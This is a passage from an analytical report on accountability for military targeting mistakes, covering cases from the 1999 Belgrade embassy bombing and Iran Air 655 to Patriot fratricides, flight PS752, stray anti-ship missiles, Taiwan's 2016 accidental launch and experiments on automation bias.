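| Analyst who wrote the 2019 note | The site had changed; perhaps that it was a school | Ask for a correction to the main database | Not at all, as far as is known |
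| DIA, which runs the database | Its entry said "military"; unclear whether it had newer information | Correct the entry or send a warning | General remarks about its analysts' care |
| Centcom's targeting staff | The military label; perhaps that it was old | Look at recent images, question the target | Interviews with investigators, unpublished |
| Senior commanders | Perhaps that intelligence was out of date | Order vetting, postpone or drop the target | Cooper promised transparency |
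| Civilian-protection staff | Nothing known, since nobody asked them to review the site | Raise doubts, if consulted | Nothing to answer for on the reported facts |
| Palantir | Unclear whether it knew what users expected of Maven | Add checks for old data earlier, explain the limits | Denied fault and changed the software |
| Hegseth | The staff cuts he had ordered; unclear what he knew of this target | Keep the staff, allow more time | Said the report would come at the right time |
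| United States as a state | What all its agencies knew between them | Any of the steps open to its own staff | No admission and no announced compensation |

The Minab strike gives little support to philosophers' concerns about responsibility gaps, because no reported fact suggests that a machine made an unforeseeable choice. Several people could apparently have obtained a recent image and had the authority to act on it, which makes this a case of diffused responsibility under Naumov and Tao's definitions. The analyst, however, had knowledge but could not cancel the strike. The accountability gap is practical, because the people who could identify those at fault control the evidence and have not released it.

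In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, much as Centcom seems to have relied on the DIA. George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the error to a congressional committee that July and said that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were overstretched. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. Neither the error nor its correction involved artificial intelligence. The difference from Minab may have more to do with the victims' government than with AI, since the United States wanted to repair its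 relations with China and was at war with Iran.

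## Investigations of air-defence missiles fired at the wrong aircraft

Air-defence crews have minutes at most to decide whether to fire, whereas the US military had years to correct its record of the school in Minab. If the approaching object is a missile, waiting may kill the crew. Investigators of air-defence mistakes often have better evidence, however, because many systems record what the radar measured. They can compare that data with what the crew reported and did.

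### Iran Air 655: a climbing airliner reported as descending

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Airliners and military aircraft shared the airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship detected the airliner, and the missiles killed all 290 people on board.

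The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that uses radar and computers to track many objects at once and display them to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Engineers who analysed the ship's data tapes found that the airliner had climbed steadily and was above 13,000 feet when Rogers gave the order. His crew had told him that it was descending and gaining speed as it flew towards the ship.

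The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an Iranian F-14. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that sends a coded query to an aircraft, whose transponder replies automatically. An operator on the *Vincennes* received one reply in a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. Fogarty's superiors thought the military reply might have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The operator had set the equipment to accept replies from the area of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

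Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats, and one of his guns had jammed. He had permission to fire once the aircraft was within 20 miles, but waited because it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. By the time it came within 10 miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

In those last moments, a petty officer repeatedly called that the aircraft was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. A psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that stress had led the petty officer to see what he expected. He may have rejected data that didn't fit because he had already decided that a fighter was attacking.

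The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. The ship's computer first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then adopted the number 4131, which another ship was using for the same aircraft. It reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere in the region. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew correctly replied that it was descending, but the number now referred to the Navy jet. This would explain the crew's answer, but it would explain the petty officer's repeated reports only if he was also following the old number.

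The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether the false reports changed the outcome. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe also thought the F-14 label had made little difference, because without it the airliner would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

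That category came from standing instructions for US forces in the Gulf to presume that every aircraft coming from Iran was an enemy. Crist ordered a correction. If Crowe was right about the label, some of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the instructions, since they classed scheduled airliners as hostile until proved otherwise. Crowe did not draw this conclusion and placed the main responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight and ignoring American warnings.

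### The case for more automation, and for less

People who favour more automation can point out that the crew misread accurate radar data. According to Time's *Blaming men not machines*, Navy leaders had feared that the inquiry would discredit Aegis, but the blame fell on its operators. Crowe concluded that the system had worked as designed and that its sensor data was accurate. A computer acting on that data would not have made the stressed crew's mistake of believing that the aircraft was descending.

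Aegis only measured the aircraft's position and movement and collected its transponder replies. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft. An automatic system would have needed rules, written by the same Navy, for deciding from this data when to fire. The airliner had left a military airfield, was flying towards the ship, had not answered warnings and had apparently sent a military code. A program that counted these facts against it might have fired even though the airliner was climbing. Automation would have saved the passengers only if its designers had treated a steady climb as strong evidence of an airliner.

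The case against more automation rests on how people around Aegis deferred to it. Captain David Carlson, on the nearby frigate *Sides*, saw the aircraft climbing on his own radar and correctly judged it to be an airliner. The Naval History and Heritage Command says he kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture.

The large screens Rogers was watching did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe proposed adding this information. Software could also have warned the crew when a spoken report contradicted the radar. The case supports this kind of automation more clearly than it supports letting a computer fire.

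### Compensation without punishment

Crowe found no "culpable conduct" on the *Vincennes*. Crist had issued an administrative censure, but a memorandum in another copy of the U.S. Department of Defense file instructed him to withdraw it. The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his time in command.

The United States told Iran in 1988 that it would offer compensation to the victims' families, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. It paid only under a 1996 settlement, after the relatives' own lawsuit had failed in *Koohi v. United States*. The settlement provided $61.8 million for the families of 248 Iranian victims. The United States explained the mistake in unusual detail but did not punish anyone for it.

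### The British Tornado

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, describes its two operating modes in a 2017 report for CNAS, a Washington research institute. In semi-automatic mode, the operators authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the computer fires unless they stop it. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators see the results of the software's analysis as icons on a screen.

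On the night of 22 March 2003, three days into the Iraq war, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend from about 18,000 feet, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for the battery. The crew queried its identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder and received no reply. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

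A Royal Air Force inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. It attributed the mistake to a series of failures, most of them outside the crew's control.

Patriot's programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. The software considered speed, height and angle of descent, according to *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. The article says the software classified one of a pair of jets as a missile because it worked within the limits people had given it, and the Tornado's descent happened to fall within them.

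An encrypted reply from the aircraft's transponder would have prevented the launch. The transponder had passed a ground check, but investigators believed that a power failure had later disabled it without triggering a warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

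The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. The two figures may be consistent, because the crew queried the transponder before firing and the missile needed time to reach the jet.

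In this case a person approved the launch, but the approval was a weak check because the crew had almost no information beyond what the system showed them. To overrule it, they would have had to ignore what seemed to be a direct threat to their lives.

### The American F/A-18

Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, among the dead. The system had reported a ballistic missile, the type of target Patriot was there to shoot down.

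In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a different mistake from the one that destroyed the Tornado. He writes that interference between neighbouring radars probably created a false track, so the screen showed a missile where there was no object. A commander ordered the launchers from "standby" to "ready", and because the battery was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, it fired as soon as they were ready. The interceptors then searched for a target with their own seekers and found White's jet.

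On this account, a person gave an order without intending to fire, and the software responded with a launch. The commander could have prevented White's death by leaving the launchers on standby, but nothing on the screen suggested this was necessary. The jet's transponder was working, but this did not help because the battery had aimed at the false track.

### What automatic operation had to do with it

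The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns and a third incident, in which the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The full report is classified, but in the public summary the board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm a slow crew. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

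How safe Patriot looks depends on whether its mistakes are counted per sortie or per engagement. There were two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But batteries engaged only eleven objects, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. Pilots would care mainly about the risk per flight, but a crew that sees a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even rare errors can account for a large share of the alarms.

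The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also criticised the encrypted IFF system, which had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and said it was puzzled by the lack of will to fix it. The physicist Theodore Postol had suggested another safeguard in April 2003, in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. He said that since Iraq's air force was not flying, there was no reason to fire at any aircraft. That rule alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down thought it was a missile, but it might have made a crew suspicious of any object that behaved like a jet.

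Excessive trust in machines, which laboratory experiments often treat as a human weakness, was also Army policy in the Patriot batteries. An operator who hesitated would have gone against training and doctrine, so those who set the doctrine deserve more of the blame than the operator who followed it.

No one had to answer publicly by name for the attack on the Tornado. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official news story, US Central Command concluded that those who shot it down had fired in perceived self-defence, and it reported no negligence. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He was right, but someone was responsible for each contributory factor. People had chosen the classification criteria, sent the battery to war without its communications equipment and planned a return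 route within range of its missiles. The inquiry led to useful changes, including a better cockpit warning, but did not publicly establish who had made those decisions.

Some of the same weaknesses remained two decades later. In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg*, which also carries Aegis, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that a Navy investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

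### Flight 752: a launcher facing the wrong way

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Iraqi bases housing American troops, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counter-attack but left Tehran's airspace open to airliners. A few hours later, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from the city's main airport. Air-defence coordinators had cleared its departure, according to AIN's *Iran says air defense system failings caused PS752 shootdown* (2020). A Revolutionary Guard unit fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board.

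The crew had recently moved the unit's Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries both radar and missiles, and had not realigned its radar correctly. Binnie (2020) reported for the defence publication Janes that Iran's civil aviation authority found an error of 107 degrees. A radar with this fault still measures distance and height correctly but shows objects in the wrong direction. At a distance of 10 kilometres, an airliner would appear about 16 kilometres from its true position. Flight 752, which was leaving Tehran's airport, therefore appeared to be flying towards the capital.

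The operator tried to report the object to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He was not supposed to fire without approval, but he decided that the object was a threat and launched a missile less than a minute after detecting it. He fired again 30 seconds later, when the object continued on its course. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Guard's aerospace commander, later said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. According to Rappler's summary of the aviation authority's report, he could have recognised an airliner despite the false direction.

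The second launch makes time pressure a weaker excuse. Canada's Forensic Team noted in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that air-defence crews commonly fire two missiles in quick succession before checking the result. This operator seems to have fired once, watched and then fired again, so he had time to reconsider. He may still have had no new information, because the radar continued to show the aircraft in the wrong place.

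The aviation authority's first report, in July 2020, emphasised the alignment error, which it said "initiated a hazard chain", according to DW. The final report, in March 2021, identified the operator's actions as the primary cause. Both explanations focus on people at or near the launcher.

The Canadian investigators thought the failures extended up the chain of command. They argued that a misalignment of more than 100 degrees should have been obvious to the unit's immediate commanders, who could have compared its reports with those of other radars. Other airliners had already left the same airport that morning, and the unit had probably discussed them with its superiors. Each departure would have been a chance to notice that aircraft appeared in the wrong direction. The chapter *Command and Control Failures* adds that a military coordination centre had the civilian radar data and flight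 information for flight 752. Iran did not explain why this information did not reach the launcher.

Canada had no access to the crew, the launcher or the military's records, so its account relied partly on what experts considered normal procedure. Its team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown. Iran had all the evidence, but it also had a reason to blame the operator. The Canadian account is more convincing on the central question of responsibility. A force can expect some operators to make mistakes in a crisis, so it normally requires them to get approval before firing. That safeguard failed here because the operator could still launch a missile after losing contact with headquarters.

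### Prison sentences and unfinished claims

In April 2023, an Iranian military court convicted ten people without publishing their names. News agencies reported that the launcher's commander was sentenced to 13 years and the other nine to between one and three years. Many of the victims' relatives rejected the trial as a sham that protected senior officials. Iran had already offered $150,000 for each person killed, but some families refused the money because they wanted the truth about the shootdown first.

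Relatives also sued in Canada, where many passengers had been living or studying. An Ontario judge ruled in 2021 that the shootdown was an intentional act of terrorism, which removed Iran's immunity under Canadian law, and later awarded the families of six victims C$107 million. Iran did not defend the case, and collecting the money is difficult. The ruling is weak evidence that the launch was deliberate, since nobody appeared in court to dispute it and Canada's investigators had found no evidence that it was planned. In 2024, another Ontario court held the airline liable as well, because it had not shown that it took proper care in allowing the flight to depart.

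Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought two cases against Iran. They filed the first at the International Court of Justice in July 2023, under a treaty on the safety of civil aviation. They brought the second in January 2024 to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, whose council can hear disputes under the Chicago Convention. The council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice. The Ukrainian news site European Pravda reported that the four states filed their joint response on 27 March 2026. By then, more than six years after the shootdown, neither case had produced a ruling on Iran's responsibility.

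### Where the errors began and who answered

In the table, the time to decide runs from when the person who fired learned of the threat.

| Case | What the machine reported | What the crew believed | Time to decide | Where the error entered | Who was punished or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Correct height and speed; one misleading military code | A descending F-14 | About four minutes | Identification, spoken reports, a rule that presumed hostility | Nobody punished; US paid in 1996 |
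| Tornado | An anti-radiation missile | The same | About one minute | Classification criteria, failed IFF, training | Nobody publicly punished; no payment known |
| F/A-18 | A ballistic missile | The same | Not public | Probably a false radar track, then automatic firing | Nobody publicly punished; no payment known |
| Flight 752 | An object in the wrong direction | A cruise missile | Less than a minute | Alignment, lost communications, unauthorised launch | Ten people convicted; Iran offered $150,000 per victim |

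Most of the crews had a system that gave them wrong information, or correct information about the wrong thing. Only the *Vincennes* crew had correct data on a nearby display that contradicted what people were saying. A rule that a person must approve each launch would not have protected the Tornado or Iran Air 655, because a person did approve those launches, but it might have saved the F/A-18. Iran already had such a rule, and its missile operator broke it.

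Iran's response was not necessarily the most accountable, although it imposed by far the harshest punishment. Its court punished the people closest to the launch, while the public learned little about their commanders' decisions. The Tor-M1 operator only partly fits Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone, because he controlled the launch and fired without permission. However, he did not decide how the network would behave when communications failed.

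American crews in 2003 had mostly followed the rules, so it was reasonable to find no negligence among them, but that finding should have led to questions about whoever wrote the rules. The public inquiries described the rule-writers' mistakes as factors and shortfalls. In Iran, the easiest decision for commanders to get right was whether to close Tehran's airspace, because it required neither a working radar nor a split-second judgement. Iran is not known to have punished anyone for leaving the airspace open.

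## Investigations of missiles that found the wrong target after launch

In most of the air-defence shootdowns, the crew misidentified the aircraft they fired at. A missile with a homing seeker can also hit a ship that nobody chose, even when the crew intended to hit the right ship or no ship at all. Four accidents of this kind at sea killed 33 people between 1982 and 2020. They are the closest real cases to the fishing boat in the philosophers' dispute, and they show whether anyone escaped blame because the missile's seeker selected the target.

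### How a seeker picks a ship

An anti-ship missile usually steers by motion sensors until it is a set distance from the target's expected position, where its seeker switches on. A radar seeker sends pulses across an arc of sea and measures the direction, distance and strength of each echo. Its software discards echoes that don't fit its settings, such as those that are too weak, and picks one of the rest. The seeker then locks on and follows only a narrow window around that echo. Anything outside the window, including the ship the crew wanted to hit, no longer affects the missile's course.

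A missile's seeker has to search everywhere the target may have gone since its position was last known. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes to travel 100 kilometres. A warship at 30 knots can move about 5 kilometres in any direction in that time, so the seeker has to search about 80 square kilometres. If the crew's information was already 20 minutes old at launch, the ship could be nearly 24 kilometres away, and the search area would be about 1,750 square kilometres. The larger area is much more likely to contain another vessel, and the crew accept that risk when they fire at an old position.

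Manufacturers keep the exact rules for choosing among echoes secret, but any simple rule can go wrong. A seeker that takes the strongest echo may select a large freighter over a small warship, and one that takes the echo nearest the expected position may select a trawler there. The strength of an echo also depends on the angle, since a ship usually reflects far more radar energy from its side than from its bow. An echo carries no information about a ship's flag, cargo or legal status, so if the intended target has left the area or is hiding behind decoys, the best remaining match may be a ship the launch crew never knew about.

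### *Atlantic Conveyor*: decoyed into another ship

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine navy jets launched Exocet missiles at British ships that the pilots had picked out on radar. The frigate *Ambuscade* fired chaff, a cloud of reflective material that produces a false echo. The missiles passed the frigate and struck *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned to carry helicopters and supplies, and twelve men died.

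*Atlantic Conveyor*, an undated account on a private website, reconstructs the missiles' final moments of flight. It argues that they must have rejected the chaff as a false target, because they seemed to search again after passing *Ambuscade*. Two large ships lay ahead. The aircraft carrier *Hermes* was coming out of its own chaff bow-on to the missiles, while the ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, turning onto an ordered course, was almost side-on and would have given the larger echo. This explanation fits how radar works, but it is based on the ships' positions and what witnesses saw, without any data from the missiles.

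A British Board of Inquiry examined the loss. Readers can consult its submission at Kew, according to The National Archives' catalogue entry *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict*, but some of the witness statements are still closed.

The seekers' switch to *Atlantic Conveyor* did not change Argentina's legal position, because a ship carrying military helicopters to a war was a lawful target. If the larger echo had come from a neutral freighter, the pilots would have acted the same way and killed civilians. *Ambuscade*'s British crew were entitled to defend their ship and could not have known where the missiles would go next. The people who sent *Atlantic Conveyor* within range of Exocets without chaff of its own had more time to consider the risk. No one is known to have been punished.

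### *Jag Vivek* and *Konarak*: ships near a practice target

On 12 December 1988, a jet from the US carrier *Constellation* fired a Harpoon missile without a warhead at an old ship serving as a target, about 80 miles off the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The missile's guidance system locked on to the Indian merchant ship *Jag Vivek* instead, according to the Los Angeles Times news brief *The Nation* (1988). The missile killed a 36-year-old crewman.

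The Navy said that the freighter was in restricted waters and had caused the missile to be "diverted", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). This wording places the blame on the ship, although the ship only reflected radar. The Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean with a notice to mariners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*. The captain, P.M. Mirchandani, replied that he was following a course the Navy had given him and had been told 40 minutes before the impact that he was out of danger. Navy officials told the newspaper that they could not confirm this and would investigate.

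Both accounts may be true, if the Navy considered only part of the closed area dangerous for that firing. At 14 knots, a freighter covers about nine nautical miles in 40 minutes, so *Jag Vivek* could still have been near the hulk when the seeker switched on. In that case, somebody on the range knew about the ship and should have told the pilot to wait. If the captain was wrong, he shares the blame for entering a closed area. But a notice only warns ships to leave, and before firing, the Navy could have checked that they had left.

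No findings or sanctions from the Navy's investigation have become public. The Iran Air families later lost *Koohi v. United States* because of a wartime rule. That rule would not have blocked a claim by the crewman's family, because this was an exercise, but other protections for the government might have.

In a similar accident in the Gulf of Oman on 10 May 2020, a missile hit the support ship *Konarak* during an Iranian naval exercise near Jask, killing 19 sailors and wounding 15. Iranian media said the frigate *Jamaran* had fired it. State television said the *Konarak* had put a practice target in position and had not moved far enough away.

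This suggests that the seeker detected both the target and the ship and followed the ship. But Iran published no missile or radar data, so the frigate's crew may instead have selected the wrong contact before launch. The official explanation attributes the error to the *Konarak*, where the casualties were. It does not explain why the frigate fired before anyone had confirmed that the other ship was clear. Firing without that confirmation would have been a failure by the frigate's officers or the exercise's directors, whatever the seeker did. Iran is not known to have punished anyone.

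### Taiwan: a missile nobody meant to fire

Taiwan's 2016 accident is much better documented and led to criminal convictions. The fullest account is *監察院公報【第 3073 期】*, a 2018 gazette from the Control Yuan, the body that investigates and impeaches Taiwanese officials.

On the morning of 1 July 2016, the corvette *Chin Chiang* was docked in Kaohsiung, where its crew were waiting for examiners. Two of its four missile positions held live Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missiles, and the other two held test sets, which imitate a missile but cannot fly. A missile can launch only if someone has attached a fire plug, a connector that carries the firing signal. Safety rules prohibited crews from attaching one to a live missile during a test.

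Chief Petty Officer Chen Ming-hsiu wrongly believed the examination required all four positions to be ready. He sent a sailor to collect four fire plugs from Lieutenant Hsu Po-wei, the weapons officer, who should have handed over only two. The sailor attached them, then removed them when the control console developed a fault. Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun found the plugs in the radar room and put them back on.

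After the repair, Chen set the console to combat mode to test the circuits. He told Kao to enter two simulated targets and left the room for five to seven minutes to report to the executive officer and get a drink of water. Kao practised the launch procedure alone. He did not notice that the console showed missile number 3 as live and ready to fire. The missile launched at 8:15, and he pressed "cancel" too late.

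The missile flew about 75 kilometres, according to DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016), and reached the area of the simulated targets in about two minutes. There it hit a trawler, the *Hsiang Li Sheng*, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring three crew members, including his son. *Fisherman killed in missile mishap* (Pan, 2016) reported that the missile went through the stern without exploding.

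The Control Yuan did not discuss why the missile hit the trawler. The seeker probably searched around the position Kao had entered for a rehearsal, where there was no warship, and selected the trawler as the best match, in which case no person would have chosen the trawler as the target.

### Who was guilty

The Kaohsiung District Prosecutors' Office charged three crew members in August 2016, according to Chen Wei-han's *MND explains cause of missile incident*. The district court convicted all three in September 2017. The Liberty Times reported the offence as causing death by negligence, and the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan navy officers jailed over deadly missile accident* specified negligence while on duty.

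| Crew member | Part in the launch | Charge and possible sentence | Sentence in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty Officer Second Class Kao | Reattached the plugs and pressed the launch button | Negligence causing death, up to 5 years | 18 months |
| Chief Petty Officer Chen | Asked for four plugs, set combat mode and left Kao alone | Neglect of duty causing an accident, 3 to 10 years | 2 years |
| Lieutenant Junior Grade Hsu | Handed over four plugs instead of two | Neglect of duty causing an accident, 3 to 10 years | 14 months |

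In June 2018, an appeal court upheld two of the sentences and reduced the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *Officer receives reduced sentence in accidental missile launch appeal* (2018).

The seeker's selection of the trawler does not seem to have affected the crew's guilt. Pan reported that prosecutors consulted a missile expert, but the charges and the published findings concern how the crew came to launch a live missile. An anti-ship missile is built to find and hit ships, so anyone who carelessly launches one towards waters used by fishermen can foresee that it may hit a fishing boat. That was enough for blame, even though nobody on the corvette could have predicted that the missile would hit this particular trawler.

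The seeker did affect which crime the crew had committed. If it had found nothing and the missile had fallen into the sea, the crew would have been just as careless, but no court could have convicted them of causing a death. A careless driver who happens to miss a pedestrian is lucky in the same way, so this luck is not unique to machines that choose targets.

The court's sentences also only partly fit Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Chen received the longest sentence even though he was out of the room when Kao pressed the button, so the court did not simply blame the person nearest the launch. But all three convicted men ranked below the ship's captain, and the causes of the accident extended much further up the chain of command.

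The examination should not have taken place, because the captain had been in command for less than three months. A staff officer at fleet headquarters had noticed this and struck the ship from the list, but a clerical error put it back. Chen testified that the *Chin Chiang* had attached fire plugs to live missiles at these examinations three years in a row, and a chief petty officer from another corvette said the same of his own ship. An examiner claimed that he had always insisted on the correct procedure, but the Control Yuan did not believe him, because crew members from both ships said he had never objected. His centre's scoring sheet cited a manual on damage to communications and electronics instead of the missile's safety instructions.

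These failures led to administrative punishment. The Navy disciplined seven officers, including its commander, Admiral Huang Shu-kuang, on the day of the launch, according to Focus Taiwan. In February 2018, the Control Yuan impeached nine people, from the missile examiner to a rear admiral, for breaking the law on public servants' duties. Their cases were still pending that June, according to a Control Yuan list.

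The console's design also contributed to the launch. After a restart, the console returned to its last mode, so an operator who expected training mode could find himself in combat mode. The Navy promised to redesign the system to prevent accidental launches, but none of the nine people impeached worked for the system's developer.

Taiwan held people accountable at several levels for a death that resulted partly from a missile's automatic target selection. Accountability was easier to obtain than it usually is for victims' families in wartime because the victims' boat was Taiwanese, Taiwan's courts could try the missile crew, and ordinary criminal law, unlike the law on war crimes, punishes negligence.

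### Recognition on board in 2025 and 2026

Newer weapons can compare more than the strength of an echo. As Storm Shadow, an Anglo-French cruise missile, nears its target, an infrared camera in its nose compares the scene with a stored picture. If the two do not match, the missile can reportedly divert to a preset crash point. Britain confirmed in 2023 that Ukraine had fired Storm Shadow, and Ukraine's general staff announced another Storm Shadow strike, on a chemical plant in the Russian city of Bryansk, in October 2025.

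This comparison guards against navigation errors but not an outdated target record, so a missile of this type might well have accepted the school in Minab as a match.

Lockheed Martin says that its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which is in service with the US Air Force and Navy, can find and attack a specific ship within a group. The Norwegian company Kongsberg says that its Naval Strike Missile can recognise ships from their infrared image. If these claims are right, the missiles should be less likely than an older radar seeker to confuse a corvette with a trawler. But a successful test against a hulk shows little about performance in a crowded fishing ground. Even a sinking in combat would not confirm the claims, because outsiders who know what the missile hit usually cannot tell which other ships its software evaluated and ruled out.

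Claims about drones require similar care. The US-German company Auterion supplies Ukraine with guidance modules that keep a drone on course toward an object the operator has already marked, even after jamming cuts the video link. The software has to follow the object but does not need to identify it. The German company Helsing claims more for its HX-2, a strike drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres that it has been building for Ukraine. Helsing says the drone can search for and re-identify targets without a data link, and that a person remains in charge of critical decisions.

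Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that the V2U, a strike drone Russia was using in the war, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined the drone's components, including a camera and a powerful Nvidia processor. The V2U could run recognition software on this hardware, but to establish that it chose a particular victim without an operator, investigators would need the software itself or a record of that flight.

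## Experiments and surveys: do people check the machine, and whom do others blame?

In several of the strikes described so far, people who could have stopped the attack relied on a machine. Patriot crews fired at objects that software had labelled as missiles, and Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Researchers can measure how often people do this by deliberately giving many people wrong advice and counting how many accept it.

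Automation bias can lead people to make errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, or errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The reported mistake at Centcom was an error of omission, whereas most experiments on military tasks measure errors of commission.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect after launch. The Navy expected to fire up to 128 missiles in one strike and to keep some circling until a target appeared. The engineer Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot, studied how many missiles one person could supervise.

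In her two-screen simulation, 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles and reassigned them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was happening. Performance seemed to fall sharply once operators were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. A similar simulation with 42 students did not confirm the estimates of how many missiles were too many, so 16 is not a fixed human limit. The share of time an operator is busy may be a better warning sign, because it also reflects the other tasks and the design of the display.

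Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether a computer should also recommend which missile to redirect. They gave 64 engineering students a paper chart of the missiles that could reach a new target. Each student did the task twice, once with the chart alone and once with symbols marking the computer's top three recommendations in order. For half of the students, the computer's top recommendation was wrong because its program could not take extra intelligence into account.

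The recommendations made the students faster but no more accurate overall, and more of them chose the wrong missile when the computer's advice was wrong. Those students also had an extra piece of information to weigh, which may have made their task harder even without the computer. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish the cause. They cite a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder that included the comparison their test lacked, with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given accurate advice did better than pilots given none, and those given wrong advice did worse.

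Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next version of the missile display should list the available missiles without recommending one. A computer can quickly work out which missiles have enough fuel and the right warhead, but the operator may have information the computer lacks, such as a report that a more important target will soon appear.

### Approving an attack and vetoing one

Cummings and Guerlain use a ten-level scale of automation from 1978. The four levels below are the most relevant to a missile strike. The second column shows what would happen if the officer in charge were distracted or overloaded.

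| What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|
| Suggests one action | No attack |
| Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No attack |
| Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Attack goes ahead |
| Acts, then informs the person | Attack has already begun |

Suppose software proposes 100 targets in an hour and an officer has time to examine 60 of them. The force leaves the other 40 alone if each attack needs the officer's consent, but attacks them unexamined if the officer can only veto. In air defence, the veto-only arrangement may save the crew, since an object nobody has time to examine could be a missile about to hit them. However, Cummings writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that Patriot operators in 2003 had only ten seconds to veto.

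Requiring an officer's consent protects people only if the officer withholds it from targets that nobody has checked. An officer whose superiors expect 100 targets an hour may approve the last 40 unread, and the force will then attack the same places as it would if the officer had only a veto. The main difference would be that the records showed 40 approvals by the officer. Cummings and Guerlain expected automation bias under both arrangements, because the person sees the computer's choice without having worked through the steps behind it.

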